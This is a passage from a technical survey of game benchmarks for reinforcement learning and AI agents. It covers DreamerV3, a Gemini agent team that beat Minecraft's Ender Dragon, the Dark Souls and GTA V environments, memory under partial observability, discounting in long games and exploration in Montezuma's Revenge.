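This function turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 300 into 5.7, so large rewards still count for more without overwhelming the network. In Bowling, where clipping discourages strikes, DreamerV3 scored 250 of a possible 300, compared with 161 for the human tester. The agent also rescales returns when their range is large but leaves small ones unchanged, to avoid amplifying noise when rewards are rare.

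The "single configuration" still allowed some settings to vary between benchmarks. The robot-control agents had 12 million parameters and the others 200 million. Hafner and colleagues also set the *replay ratio*, the number of remembered steps the agent trains on for each new one, to fit each benchmark's budget. It was 32 for Minecraft and 1,024 for one set of small tests. They found that larger networks and higher ratios generally improve results, so these choices affect the scores.

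DreamerV3 trained a separate agent from scratch for each task, so the study shows that the learning method works across domains, but not that skills learned in one transfer to another. The method also did not lead in every game. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 1,852, behind PPO with 2,368 and the human tester with 4,753. Its learning settings needed no adjustment for Minecraft, but the game itself had to be adjusted.

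### The Gemini 4 agents and the Ender Dragon

Minecraft's traditional final challenge is the Ender Dragon, which lives in a dimension called the End. To reach it, a player has to collect rare materials in another dimension, the Nether, then find an underground portal. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Google DeepMind's account of the project, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report that a team of four AI agents defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

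The agents were copies of a general-purpose coding model. Each controlled a player by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. A program could, for example, make the player walk to a location and mine all the nearby iron ore, then report the player's position, health and inventory as text. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and coordinated through the game's chat and shared notes. Their instructions stated the goal in one paragraph and contained no strategy.

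The team had diamonds within two hours. To find the portal, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards it, from different places and calculated where their paths crossed. The estimate was only 43 metres off. The dragon killed the players 69 times, and it took about 21 hours for an agent to point out that crystals on top of ten pillars kept healing the dragon. The players then climbed stacks of dirt, destroyed the crystals and killed the dragon.

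Faldor and colleagues list the help the agents had. Mineflayer planned their routes and gave them the dragon's internal state and the exact positions of nearby blocks, even those behind solid rock. The game ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage. The model already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The agents could also search the web, though none of their programs made a network request and they mentioned no web source in their chat.

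This run therefore measured something different from the diamond experiments. DreamerV3 started with no knowledge and learned the game by playing it, while the Gemini agents had to turn existing knowledge into working code and follow a plan for more than a day. Hafner and colleagues had already set apart Voyager, an earlier language-model agent, because it also used Mineflayer, which people had built specifically for Minecraft. The same reservation applies to the Gemini agents, which could perform with a single line of code an action that took Video PreTraining's agent 60 correct steps.

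The four players died 605 times, but they respawned in the same world and often recovered their belongings. In the MineRL contest and the DreamerV3 experiments, each death would have ended the episode. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, so there is no success rate to compare with 20% or 0.4%. Running the model for the four players cost about $520 at introductory prices. That figure excludes the cost of training the model, whereas training accounts for most of the cost of Video PreTraining.

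Two hobbyist projects had also reported killing the dragon, under different conditions. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. The other played on Peaceful, the easiest setting, in a fixed world that human speedrunners use. Google's agents had only Mineflayer and its route planner as ready-made tools and played in a random world, but each had three teammates and an easier setting than the Claude agent.

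## Dark Souls and Grand Theft Auto V, two benchmarks of 2026

Blizzard built a research interface for StarCraft II, and Microsoft built one for Minecraft. Most publishers offer no such interface, so researchers have to extract observations and rewards from a game that wasn't designed to provide them, or write a substitute. *DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) presents the Dark Souls Learning Environment, which runs the original game and extracts observations and rewards from it. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds missions from Grand Theft Auto V in a separate simulator.

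Dark Souls is a 2011 action role-playing game known for its difficulty, and *Dark Souls: Remastered* is its 2018 reissue. The player controls a warrior seen from behind and has to defeat a series of bosses, powerful enemies that each attack in their own way. An earlier project, *Learning Dark Souls Combat Through Pixel Input With Neuroevolution* (O'Connor, Parker and Bugti, 2025), used only the picture on the screen. Its software estimated the remaining health by counting pixels in the red health bars. The project trained agents by neuroevolution, which repeatedly alters a population of neural networks and keeps the ones that play best. The agents won up to about 35% of their fights against the Asylum Demon, the game's first boss. The software supported only that boss and one copy of the game per machine.

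### Running the game and reading its memory

DSLE covers all 22 bosses. It runs the unmodified Windows game in a container, an isolated package of software, on a Linux machine, and uses the program Wine to translate between the two systems. Each copy of the game has its own virtual screen and save folder, so several can run side by side. The agent plays through ordinary key presses and mouse clicks.

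A running game keeps values such as the boss's health in the computer's memory, and Linux allows another program to read them. DSLE starts from known addresses and follows a chain of further addresses to each value. It reads the player's health, the boss's health, and a marker that records whether the boss is dead. These values determine the reward and when the episode ends, but the learning agents see only the picture. Reading memory is more reliable than counting red pixels, but the chains depend on how the game arranges its data, so an update could break them.

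To start a new fight, DSLE copies a saved game into the save folder, clicks through the menus, loads the character and walks to the boss. The saved game fixes the character's strength and equipment. The agent chooses among 14 actions: four directions of movement, four rolls, a backward step, a light and a strong attack, healing, and two mouse clicks for parrying. DSLE holds each action for 250 milliseconds, so the agent makes four decisions a second. By default, DSLE keeps the camera fixed on the boss, so the agent doesn't have to aim.

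Gezgin and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning agents with the following reward at each step:

r = −0.001 + (boss health removed) − 0.25 × (player health lost) + 100 if the boss dies − 10 if the player dies

Both health terms in the reward are fractions of full health. An agent that removes half of the boss's health and then dies, without healing, gets about −9.75, and one that dies without landing a blow gets −10.25, so fighting better adds very little reward until the agent starts to win. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gezgin and colleagues used, the effective horizon is 25 seconds.

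### The replay test

Researchers had to add sticky actions to Atari because its games play out identically when given the same inputs. To find out whether Dark Souls needs a similar rule, Gezgin and colleagues started ten fights against the Asylum Demon from the same saved position and repeated the same sequence of inputs in each, beginning with attack, step forward, attack, roll forward, for up to 200 steps. The health values differed between runs by step 12, three seconds into the fight. The fights lasted between 134 and 200 steps.

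The test does not separate randomness in the boss's behaviour from small errors in the timing of key presses. Timing errors alone can make a replay drift. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) recorded people playing several other commercial games for five minutes, in passages without random enemy behaviour, and replayed the inputs. The replays visibly departed from the originals after about one minute in games with joystick control and about three minutes in games with buttons only. Dark Souls diverged much sooner, which points to randomness in the fight itself, though the two tests used different measures.

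Divergence also doesn't prove that an agent has to watch the fight. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop agents on SMAC to test this. Gezgin and colleagues did not, but their scripted controller gives some indication of the answer. It won 63 of 100 fights against the Asylum Demon without using the picture, by healing when the player's health fell below 40% and otherwise alternating between walking forward and attacking.

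### Results on five bosses

Gezgin and colleagues chose five bosses for their main experiments: the Asylum Demon; the Capra Demon, who fights alongside two dogs in a tiny arena; Chaos Witch Quelaag, who covers the ground with lava; the pair Ornstein and Smough; and Gwyn, the game's final boss. The same low-level starting character faced all five.

The comparison covers random play, the scripted controller, PPO, DQN and SCOPE, an evolutionary method. SCOPE compresses each picture into a small set of numbers and turns them into an action with only 1,514 adjustable parameters. The table gives wins and fights, with the last four bosses combined.

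| Method | What it receives | Asylum Demon | Other four bosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | Nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Scripted controller | Health values from memory | 63 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| PPO | Picture | 5 of 1,971 | 0 of 19,308 |
| DQN | Picture | 8 of 2,469 | 0 of 32,978 |
| SCOPE | Picture | 1,065 of 5,000 | 0 of 20,000 |

PPO and DQN won about 0.3% of their fights against the first Dark Souls boss, which isn't evidence that they learned. Random play could lose 100 fights in a row and still be just as good, because a player who wins 0.3% of the time would lose all 100 about three times in four. The learning curves for both methods stayed flat on every boss.

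SCOPE won 21% of its fights against the Asylum Demon over all of training and 43% in its best generation. Gezgin and colleagues compare the 43% with the 35% from 2025 and call SCOPE the strongest evolutionary agent on this boss. That lead is uncertain because the two projects used different software, picture sizes and decision rates, and the best result of many generations is partly luck. SCOPE also had 1,000 fights per training run, while PPO averaged 394 and DQN 494.

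Because every method scored zero on the harder bosses, Gezgin and colleagues also report how long agents survived and how much damage they did. Against the Capra Demon and Gwyn, agents typically died within 7 to 19 seconds. Longer survival did not necessarily mean better play. Against Quelaag, agents lasted 52 to 68 seconds but did little damage, because she approaches slowly and her lava and ranged attacks killed them before they had engaged her.

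### The cost of real time

Each PPO and DQN run had a budget of 100,000 steps, which is just under seven hours of play at four decisions a second. The runs took longer, 9 to 21 hours for PPO and 12 to 41 hours for DQN, mainly because of the time between fights.

The Capra Demon was the least time-efficient boss to train on. DQN fought it about 2,500 times per run, and the average fight lasted ten seconds. If this was the 41-hour run and resets account for all the extra time, each reset would have taken around 50 seconds, five times as long as the fight itself. Because every fight needs a reset, an agent gets the least practice per hour on the bosses that kill it fastest.

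Running several copies of the game at once shortens training. Gezgin and colleagues normally ran five per machine, but managed 30 on a machine with a high-end graphics card and 128 gigabytes of memory. Even 30 copies produce at most 120 decisions a second, not counting time lost to resets, far fewer than a single copy of the ALE.

SoulsGym, an older environment for Dark Souls III, saves time by writing to the game's memory as well as reading it. According to its documentation, SoulsGym keeps both fighters at full health inside the game and tracks the health they lose separately. When one of them would have died, it returns both to their starting positions without reloading. It can also speed up the game, but the developers recommend at most three times normal speed because the computer still has to draw every frame. Only one copy of the game can run on each machine, so a companion project,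 SoulsAI, collects experience from several machines at once. Training can still take several days.

These shortcuts change the task. The boss in SoulsGym's first environment never loses health inside the game, so it never enters its second phase, and researchers have to train for each phase separately.

### Whether reinforcement learning fails here

Gezgin and colleagues conclude that PPO and DQN cannot learn within the budget of 100,000 decisions, and add that their results do not establish how hard any boss would be with unlimited training. Their conclusion is sound, but it does not show that reinforcement learning fails at Dark Souls, because 100,000 decisions is very little for these two algorithms. In the usual Atari test, DQN makes 50 million.

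The settings made learning even harder. DQN began with random moves and cut their share to 1% over the first 10,000 steps, but the network started learning only after that, when the agent had almost stopped exploring. Gezgin and colleagues also describe the input as a single 84-by-84-pixel image. Without frame stacking or memory, an agent cannot see whether the demon's hammer is going up or coming down. They used one set of rules for all bosses and did not tune it, which makes the comparison fair but not a good test of what a well-tuned agent could do.

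Other projects have had more success with boss fights. SoulsGym's developers report a 45% win rate against Iudex Gundyr, the first boss of Dark Souls III. Their agent received exact positions and animation timings instead of images, which made learning far easier.

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) used a more comparable training budget in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on boss fights in Hollow Knight, a two-dimensional game from 2017, for 100,000 steps, or about 3.1 hours of play. The agents learned from images and, like DreamerV3, practised in a learned model of the game. STORM, the baseline, learned to play well, and a version that tracked the player and the boss as separate objects learned faster. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a budget of this size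 can be enough for some learning methods. Gezgin and colleagues list such model-based agents as future work.

Results depend heavily on the saved character as well as the algorithm. In a second study, Gezgin and colleagues gave SCOPE a much stronger character, with all its attributes at level 50, and tested it against all 22 bosses. SCOPE won 96% of its fights against the Capra Demon, whereas it had won none of 5,000 with the starting character. It won 88% against the Taurus Demon, 16% against Pinwheel and 8% against the Bell Gargoyles, but failed against most of the others.

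The Capra Demon's zero therefore reflected the weak character at least as much as the agent's play. The same may apply to Gwyn, whom people normally meet at the end of the game with a character they have strengthened along the way. Using one character for every boss keeps the rules uniform but makes the late bosses unnaturally hard, and the experiments include no human players to show what is possible with that character. Gezgin and colleagues did not test PPO or DQN with the stronger character. Doing so would be an easy way to find out whether the two algorithms can learn when wins are less rare.

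Better equipment is not enough to win every fight. The Bed of Chaos, for instance, has a single point of health, but the player has to destroy two targets while the floor collapses.

### GTAGym rebuilds the missions

GTAGym's benchmark uses recreated tasks and still images instead of running Grand Theft Auto V. Chen and colleagues watched walkthrough videos of 75 story missions and divided the missions into short tasks, such as driving to a destination, following someone or landing a plane. They rebuilt 103 of these tasks in Babylon.js, software for 3D graphics in a web browser, starting from the openly available game environment GTA_SZ. Its city has a different layout from the game's, so they looked for routes with about as many turns as the originals. Another 47 tasks, all shooting or sniping, use still images from the real game.

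Since the researchers control the simulator, they can check results without searching another program's memory. A driver succeeds by coming within 24 metres of the destination, and a walker within 3 metres. To stop a fleeing car, the agent must hit it from the front and keep it below 3 metres a second for 1.5 seconds while staying just ahead of it. In the shooting tasks, the software checks whether the shot landed in a region the researchers marked on the image.

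Chen and colleagues tested six general-purpose AI models, which received screenshots and output key presses and mouse movements. Three people who had completed the original game provided the human baseline.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 100% | 100% |
| Road driving | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Stopping a vehicle | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Escaping pursuers | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying | 8.3% | 45.8% |
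| All 150 tasks | 70.9% | 89.8% |

The best model got these scores with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which summarises earlier play when the history grows long. The same model scored 66.4% with a simpler setup that kept only the last few screenshots in the three-dimensional tasks.

By default, the simulated world stops while the model decides what to do. When Chen and colleagues let the world keep moving, the success rate of another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the 103 three-dimensional tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. It still completed every task on foot or indoors but failed all the tasks that involved following, stopping or escaping from someone. On average, about 14 seconds of game time passed per decision, long enough for a car to disappear. The benchmark's main scores therefore measure whether a model can choose good actions, not whether it can do so in time. DSLE's agents, by contrast,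 had to act while the boss kept attacking.

GTAGym can also generate new tasks for training. Chen and colleagues used 50 generated walking tasks to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by adjusting a small set of added weights. A success earned 1 point, a failed attempt earned up to 0.3 for the distance covered, and attempts of more than 100 rounds lost 0.1. The model's success rate on the benchmark's walking tasks, which it had not trained on, rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. It also improved at climbing and water tasks, got worse at shooting, and still failed every flying task.

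### Testing the copy against the original

Chen and colleagues then tested the model on 100 tasks in the real Grand Theft Auto V. Its success rate rose from 15% before training to 23% afterwards. The real game lacks the automatic scoring that makes the copy practical for training, so people judged each attempt from a video, for example by checking whether the route on the map disappeared on arrival.

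A gain of eight tasks in 100 is encouraging but small enough that chance could account for much of it. The untrained model completed 15% of the real tasks, but it would have completed about 23% if it had done as well in each category as it did in the rebuilt version. The real game may therefore be harder than the rebuilt version, although the two sets of tasks also came from partly different missions.

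### Faithfulness, speed, repeatability and legality

Researchers have tried several compromises between the original game and a copy. OpenAI's Universe platform offered Grand Theft Auto V in 2016, running its games on a remote server. According to *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment*, this lowered the frame rate and lengthened training. Magne and colleagues freeze a commercial game between decisions, without changing its code, by intercepting the computer's clock, which games use to keep time. This gives slow agents time to choose an action, but the software does not detect success, so people judged the results on the 30 tasks.

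| Project | What runs | How researchers determine success | Speed | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLE | Unmodified game | Game memory | Real time, up to 30 copies per machine | Replays diverge by step 12 |
| SoulsGym | Game with altered memory | Game memory | Up to three times real time recommended, one copy | Fixed seeds do not reproduce results |
| NitroGen | Ten games with an intercepted clock | Human judges | Game waits for the agent | Replays hold for one to three minutes |
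| GTAGym | Rebuilt missions and still images | Simulator's own data | Game waits for the agent, many copies | Saved seeds recreate generated tasks |

Emulators avoid much of this difficulty for old games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses snapshots of the console's entire memory, so the same snapshot and actions always produce the same result. A Dark Souls save file restores the character and their location, but not everything in the computer's memory.

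A modern commercial game can also make a faithful, fast and repeatable benchmark, at least if it is turn-based. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, run the card game's own compiled code without its graphics. They had to patch some of it, including about 500 functions that involve the user interface, but kept the original rules. Given the same seed and choices, the game repeats exactly, and in one test 3,765 restarts from intermediate positions produced no mismatch in what the agent observed. Each released agent trained on more than a billion decisions, which would take one copy of DSLE about eight years.

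That approach would be much harder with Dark Souls, where physics, animation and timing are part of the fight. For such games, a rebuilt simulator is good for training, but researchers still need the original game to check whether the skills carry over.

The legal position also differs. DSLE users must own a copy of the game, and Gezgin and colleagues run all their instances from one installation. Owning a copy does not settle whether the publisher allows researchers to read the game's memory or run 30 copies at once, whereas Blizzard has a licence written for AI research. O'Connor and colleagues argued in 2025 that working from the screen reduces ethical concerns about modifying games. SoulsGym modifies its game the most, and its developers advise users to stay offline to avoid a ban from multiplayer games. GTAGym's rebuilt missions need no copy of Grand Theft Auto V, but its shooting tasks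 still contain images from the game, so rebuilding removes only part of the dependence on the publisher.

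## What hidden information and long games add

Researchers moved from Atari to StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Minecraft partly because these games hide information and because an early choice may not matter until thousands of decisions later. In principle, both properties make a game harder. The added difficulty depends on what the agent observes, how often it acts and when it is rewarded, which all vary between experiments on the same game.

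### How much the games hide

The full state of an Atari game fits into the console's 128 bytes of memory, and most of what matters is on the screen. A single frame mainly lacks motion, which a stack of four frames shows. *POPGym* (2023), which introduced a set of memory tests, counts even Montezuma's Revenge as nearly fully observable. The player sees only one room at a time, but the screen also shows the score and the player's items. Blackjack hides the dealer's face-down cards, but the ALE did not support it in 2015.

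Castro argues that researchers should still treat Atari as partially observable, since changing the number of stacked or skipped frames greatly affects DQN's scores. Reward clipping also hides information, but it is the researchers' choice, not a property of the game.

Frame stacking does not help much with the fog of war. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II agents made 2.8 decisions a second, so four stacked observations span about one second. To use what its scout saw two minutes ago, an agent would have to stack 336 observations. It therefore needs a memory that summarizes the past.

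Two agents can play the same game with very different amounts of hidden information, depending on their interfaces. OpenAI Five's input kept the last known values of heroes lost in the fog, so the agent did not have to remember them. Mineflayer gave the Gemini 4 agents data on blocks hidden behind rock.

### Agents with and without memory

A simple way to test whether a game demands memory is to train one agent with memory and one without. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and gave the network a single frame at a time. They trained it on sequences of ten steps and compared it with a DQN that received ten stacked frames, so both had access to the same history. To hide information, they blanked out each screen with probability 0.5.

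In flickering Pong, the agent with the LSTM scored 12.1 and the DQN −9.9, on a scale from −21 to 21. But across ten flickering games, the LSTM gave no systematic advantage, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 against the DQN's 1,686. On normal screens, the agent with the LSTM scored 2,875 in Frostbite against the DQN's 519, although four frames show everything that matters in that game. A higher score therefore does not prove that an agent used its memory to recover missing information.

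The LSTM did help when conditions changed. Hausknecht and Stone trained one agent with an LSTM and one without on normal games, then tested both on flickering ones. Both got worse, but the agent with the LSTM kept more of its original score.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared agents with and without memory, using their FullyConv network in the StarCraft II mini-games. In FindAndDefeatZerglings, three marines search a map for enemies that are mostly outside the camera's view, so remembering where they have already looked should help. The network scored 45 without memory and 44 with it. In DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings, memory raised the score from 62 to 96, but the novice human tester scored 729. Both agents played so badly that the difference between their scores is little evidence of what the game requires. In CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent scored 3,351 with memory and 3,978 without it.

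Agents without memory did better than agents with memory in the full game of StarCraft in 2017 and against the built-in AI in AlphaStar Unplugged. The opponents were scripted and a network with memory is harder to train, so these results do not show that StarCraft can be played well without memory.

### Changing only what the agent sees

A better experiment changes only the observations and keeps the game and the network the same. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a game *memory improvable* if agents that receive more information about its state score higher than agents that receive less, with other factors roughly equal.

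Three versions of the board game Battleship illustrate how to measure the value of memory. In the first, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees a grid of all its previous hits and misses, which is the information a perfect memory would supply. The third also shows the ships. The score of an agent without memory in the first version is the least an agent with memory should achieve, and the score in the second is the most it could achieve. Comparing the first version with the third would overstate the value of memory, because even a perfect memory wouldn't show the agent where the ships are.

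Tao and colleagues also found that some popular tests do not measure memory well. In simulated robot tasks that hide the speed or position of the joints, agents with memory often beat memoryless agents that received all the measurements. Recovering the hidden values cannot explain this advantage, so something else about the network must have helped. Network width and the number of parallel simulations also changed the results.

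Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called POBAX, with recommended settings for each task. Three algorithms with memory did better than an agent that had only the basic observations and worse than one with more information, as expected if memory is what limits performance. One task is based on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that already hides part of its world, but they also had to hide the player's inventory to get a useful gap between the agents. POBAX leaves out opponents with unknown plans, which are a main reason for scouting in StarCraft.

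Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten games inspired by Atari titles, board games and card games, each with an open version that shows everything and a hidden version that doesn't. In the hidden version of Breakout, for instance, the ball disappears. The rules, picture sizes and five actions are the same in both versions. They measure two differences:

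Observability Gap = score with memory in the open version − score with memory in the hidden version

Memory Bias = score with memory in the open version − score without memory in the open version

The Gap shows how much the agent loses by having to work out the missing information. The Bias shows how much memory helps or hurts when there is nothing to remember. Together they explain the score in the hidden version:

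score with memory in the hidden version = score without memory in the open version + Bias − Gap

Wang and colleagues compared seven types of memory, with five runs each. GDN and MinGRU had almost identical average scores in the versions with hidden information, 0.469 and 0.471 out of 1. GDN's Gap was smaller by 0.090, but its Bias was worse by 0.091. GDN therefore recovered the hidden information better, and some other drawback of its design cancelled that advantage. The Bias was negative for all seven types, so adding memory lowered the average score in games that did not need it. This may also partly explain why memoryless agents did well in StarCraft II.

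The trained networks also used their memory badly. In the open versions, an agent needs only the current picture, yet pictures from the first two-thirds of the game still strongly influenced its value estimates. Adding noise to one past picture could change the agent's decisions much later. Wang and colleagues suggest that this misuse of memory is one cause of the negative Bias, but they have not proved it.

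*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) tests whether agents have to learn what to remember. The researchers froze the network's memory before training and trained only the other parts. On POPGym Arcade's MineSweeper and Navigator, agents with frozen and trained memories ended with similar scores, and one type of memory could do better when frozen. A game may therefore require an agent to remember without requiring it to learn what to remember.

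For StarCraft, the corresponding experiment would train the same agents with the fog of war switched on and off. SMACv2 comes close in unit combat, where researchers can vary whether an agent sees the enemies its teammates spotted first. A thorough version for the full game would take a lot of computing time. POPGym Arcade runs about 10,000 times faster than Atari emulators on ordinary processors, while one copy of StarCraft II on a tournament map produces only about 25 to 90 decisions a second.

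### The arithmetic of long games

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon of 100 decisions lasts about 7 seconds in Atari and 36 seconds in StarCraft II, at 2.8 decisions a second. The StarCraft agent looks further ahead only because it acts less often, and 36 seconds is still a small part of a match. A win after 20 minutes comes 3,360 decisions after the start, so at the start it is worth

0.99³³⁶⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

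of its full value. The errors in a network's estimates are much larger than this, so the agent cannot tell a winning opening from a losing one. For the win to keep half its value, the discount factor would have to be

γ = 0.5^(1/3360) ≈ 0.9998

For a game of N decisions, the required factor is about 1 − 0.69/N. The table gives this factor for four games at the decision rates used in earlier experiments.

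| Game | Decisions a second | Length | Decisions | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | γ that keeps half the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 15 | 30 minutes | 27,000 | 7 seconds | 0.99997 |
| StarCraft II | 2.8 | 20 minutes | 3,360 | 36 seconds | 0.9998 |
| Dota 2 | 7.5 | 45 minutes | 20,250 | 13 seconds | 0.99997 |
| Minecraft | 20 | 30 minutes | 36,000 | 5 seconds | 0.99998 |

An Atari game that lasts until the time limit has eight times as many decisions as this StarCraft match. But Atari agents can usually learn with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, because most of the games award points every few seconds. An agent that looks only seven seconds ahead will often end with a high score. The win/loss reward in StarCraft II comes only at the end of the match, so it provides no such short-term feedback.

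Long-delayed rewards are a problem in some Atari games as well as in StarCraft. In Skiing, the player has to pass through a series of gates and gets a five-second penalty for each one missed, but the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022), a physics study that also tested its learning method on Atari, puts the lowest workable discount factor for Skiing at 0.998. The study's agent beat Agent57 at Skiing with less than 0.1% of the computation. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they had chosen a discount factor that suited Skiing, while Agent57 had to find one by itself.

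*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses its discount factor automatically during training. It learns 32 policies with discount factors between 0.99 and 0.9999, which correspond to horizons from 7 seconds to 11 minutes. A separate program tracks which policies have recently earned the highest scores and uses those more often. OpenAI instead raised its agent's discount factor by hand during training, and AlphaStar did not discount its win/loss reward at all.

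Making decisions less often also shortens the problem. TStarBot1 acted about every two seconds, so a 20-minute match had only 600 decisions. With γ = 0.99, a win at the end would be worth 0.0024 at the start, about a trillion times as much as for an agent that makes 2.8 decisions a second. But acting less often makes control less precise, as in the ViZDoom shooting task.

### Montezuma's Revenge

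Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues distinguish two problems. In Skiing, the agent gets a reward in every run but has to work out which of its actions affected it, a problem known as *credit assignment*. In Montezuma's Revenge, the problem is *exploration*, because an agent that moves at random almost never gets a reward to learn from. Before Agent57, the strongest agents beat the human tester in 51 or 52 of the 57 Atari games, but often learned nothing in the others.

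The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key in the room where the player starts. To reach it, the player climbs down a ladder, jumps onto a pole and then a platform, climbs down another ladder, jumps over an enemy and climbs a third ladder. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN still scored 0 after 200 million frames. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each part of the route, so every additional part makes success much less likely.

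One example is a simple game in which the player walks along a cliff. At each of N steps, one of two actions moves the player forward and the other sends them over the edge. Only the last step gives a reward. Random play takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach it, or about a million for N = 20 and a trillion for N = 40. Raising the discount factor doesn't help, since the agent has not yet received any reward to discount.

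Salimans and Chen avoided most of this exploration by recording one successful game and starting the agent near its end. Once the agent did as well as the recording from there, they moved the starting point back a little, and repeated this until it could play from the beginning. In the cliff game, the training needed then grows with N², which is 1,600 for N = 40. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording, after training on 50 billion frames. With sticky actions, its average fell to 10,000, so it had not learned to cope well with small changes.

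Montezuma's Revenge also requires planning. Its first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To open the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier ones closed and give up the points for opening them. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gave an agent extra reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. With this reward, the agent learned to deal with nearby obstacles but not to save its keys.

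The best recent results come from searching the game before training a policy. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of the game at once, each making mostly random moves. When the player in one copy loses a life, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the highest-scoring one, breaking ties in favor of the less familiar situation. They then train an agent on the best games with the backward method that Salimans and Chen used.

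With sticky actions, the resulting agents averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore and 8,152 for Random Network Distillation. In Pitfall!, they averaged 101,972. No agent in Lintunen and Machado's comparison had scored above zero in Pitfall!, but those agents could not return to saved positions and trained for only 200 million frames. Mhammedi and Cohan used up to 600 million frames for each search and far more to train the final agents. The final agents play without saved positions, but the search depends on them, and although the ALE can restore a game at any point, a ranked match on Battle.net cannot be rewound.

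### Measuring difficulty

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the length of the game alone. They call it the effective horizon, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor, so *lookahead horizon* is a clearer name. It is based on a simple method of playing. At each step, the method tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes the game m times with random moves after each, and chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average result. For a game with A actions, the lookahead horizon is

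H = k + log_A(m)

using the values of k and m that find the best policy most cheaply. For a game of T steps, the method needs about T²·Aᴴ steps of play. The worst case for any learning method is about T·Aᵀ, so a game with a small H can be easy even if it is long.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, H is about as large as T if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the cliff game. If every correct action earns a point, H is small and hardly grows with the length of the game. Delaying the reward doesn't necessarily make a game hard. H also stays small if the game awards all those points at the end, because an agent that plays randomly after a correct action still gets a higher total on average.

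In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this task in under 1.5 million steps. With H at 10.2, the formula gives about 180 million, which is far too high but much closer than the worst case of about 10²⁵.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 shortened tasks from Atari and two other benchmarks. Its predictions of PPO's training times had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual figures, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. DQN's training times predicted PPO's about as well, with a correlation of 0.77. The measure was less successful at predicting how much faster learning would be with extra rewards along the way. Its correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

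These tasks had no randomness, so *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with sticky actions. Its new algorithm, SQIRL, explores only by random play and looks a few steps ahead. SQIRL found the best policy in 85% of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed. This suggests that the two standard algorithms mostly solve games in which random play gives some indication of which actions are good.

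This may help explain the early StarCraft II results. An agent that plays randomly with ordinary commands almost never beats the built-in AI, so its average result is about the same whatever it does first. With TStarBots' macro-actions, even random choices sometimes won or tied, so some openings could lead to better average results than others. Human replays helped AlphaStar in a similar way, because it started exploring from sensible play. In self-play, the opponent is about as strong as the agent, and Mhammedi and Cohan point out that the agent can therefore still find better strategies.

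Nobody can check this explanation by calculating H for StarCraft II, because the calculation requires a list of every game state. The largest tasks in the 2023 study had tens of millions of states and lasted at most 200 steps.

Two papers of 2026 on language-model agents propose measures that need no such list. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that an agent can fail more often at a longer task simply because it has more chances to make a mistake. They therefore test the agent on each stage separately, predict its success on the whole task from the results, and compare this with its actual success:

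horizon residual = log(predicted success rate / actual success rate)

An agent that completes each of the 12 steps towards a Minecraft diamond 90% of the time has a predicted success rate of 28%. If it succeeds only 14% of the time, the residual is log 2, or about 0.69, and something beyond the number of steps must be making the task harder. The agent might, for example, reach the later stages with too few materials, but the residual does not identify the cause.

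*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect player would need. An agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple step has not solved a long task. By this standard, the 27 hours the Gemini 4 agents took to defeat the Ender Dragon overstate the task's length, since the agents spent many of those hours on failed attacks.

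## Comparing results across games

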